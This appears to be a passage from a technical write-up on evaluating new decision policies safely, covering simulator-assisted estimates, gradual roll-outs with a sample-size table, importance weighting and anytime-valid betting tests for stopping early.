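If real and simulated returns have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, the differences between them have a fifth of the variance of the real returns. With plenty of simulated episodes, the evaluator then needs about a fifth as many real episodes. If the correlation is below 0.5, the differences have more variance than the real returns.

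In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea to sequences of decisions, using importance weights when the real data come from another policy. They tested their methods on inventory management, robot control, sepsis treatment and hospital records. Their confidence intervals contained the true values about as often as intended, and were at least as narrow as those of valid methods that used only real data. The correction still requires real data on the actions being evaluated, because the simulator's errors in predicting an action's effects can't be measured without data on that action.

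### Gradual roll-outs

A gradual roll-out gives the new policy a small share of the traffic and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an A/B test that splits visitors equally needs 10,000 visitors to estimate the difference between two policies accurately enough. If rewards have the same variance under both policies, giving the new policy a smaller share requires the following total numbers of visitors for the same accuracy.

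| Share given the new policy | Total visitors needed | Visitors who get the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 27,778 | 2,778 |
| 5% | 52,632 | 2,632 |
| 1% | 252,525 | 2,525 |

Sending 1% of visitors to the new policy needs 25 times as many visitors as an even split to reach the same precision, but only about halves the number exposed to the new policy. The main safety benefit is the extra time to notice a problem and stop.

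An A/B test normally compares the two groups' averages. If the system records action probabilities, importance weighting can recover some of the lost accuracy by using every visitor to evaluate both policies. In Wan and colleagues' three-action example, with the same average squared reward for every action, cutting the new policy's share from 50% to 20% requires about 15% more visitors with importance weighting, compared with 56% more without it. SEPEC's safe design needs fewer visitors than either split.

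Checking results repeatedly to decide when to stop raises the chance of a false alarm, from 5% to about 19% for a standard test checked at ten evenly spaced times. Betting avoids this because its 5% limit covers the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) uses this property to build confidence intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops, and uses a simulator to help choose the bets. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) tracks several policies at once and drops those that are clearly worse. In its experiments, stopping early took substantially fewer trials than fixing the sample size in advance.

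Suppose the old policy draws complaints from 1% of visitors, and an evaluator bets that the new policy's rate is 3%. Each complaint triples the stake, and each visitor without one lowers it by about 2%. If the rate really is 3%, the test stops after roughly 250 visitors on average, with about five more complaints than the old policy would have caused. But the estimated complaint rate is then accurate only to within about one percentage point, and it tends to be too high because the test stops on a bad run. If the true rate is 1.5%, the stake tends to shrink, so the test will probably miss the increase. Detecting smaller increases takes smaller bets and more visitors.

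In chiller plants, a cautious roll-out means running the new policy for short periods or at one plant out of many, because a plant has no user traffic to split between policies. Short periods can miss harm that builds up slowly.

Stopping rules also can't prevent the first accident. If a stage of n trials has no accidents, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/n. The expected number of accidents could therefore be as high as three in another stage of the same size, and thirty in a stage ten times as large.
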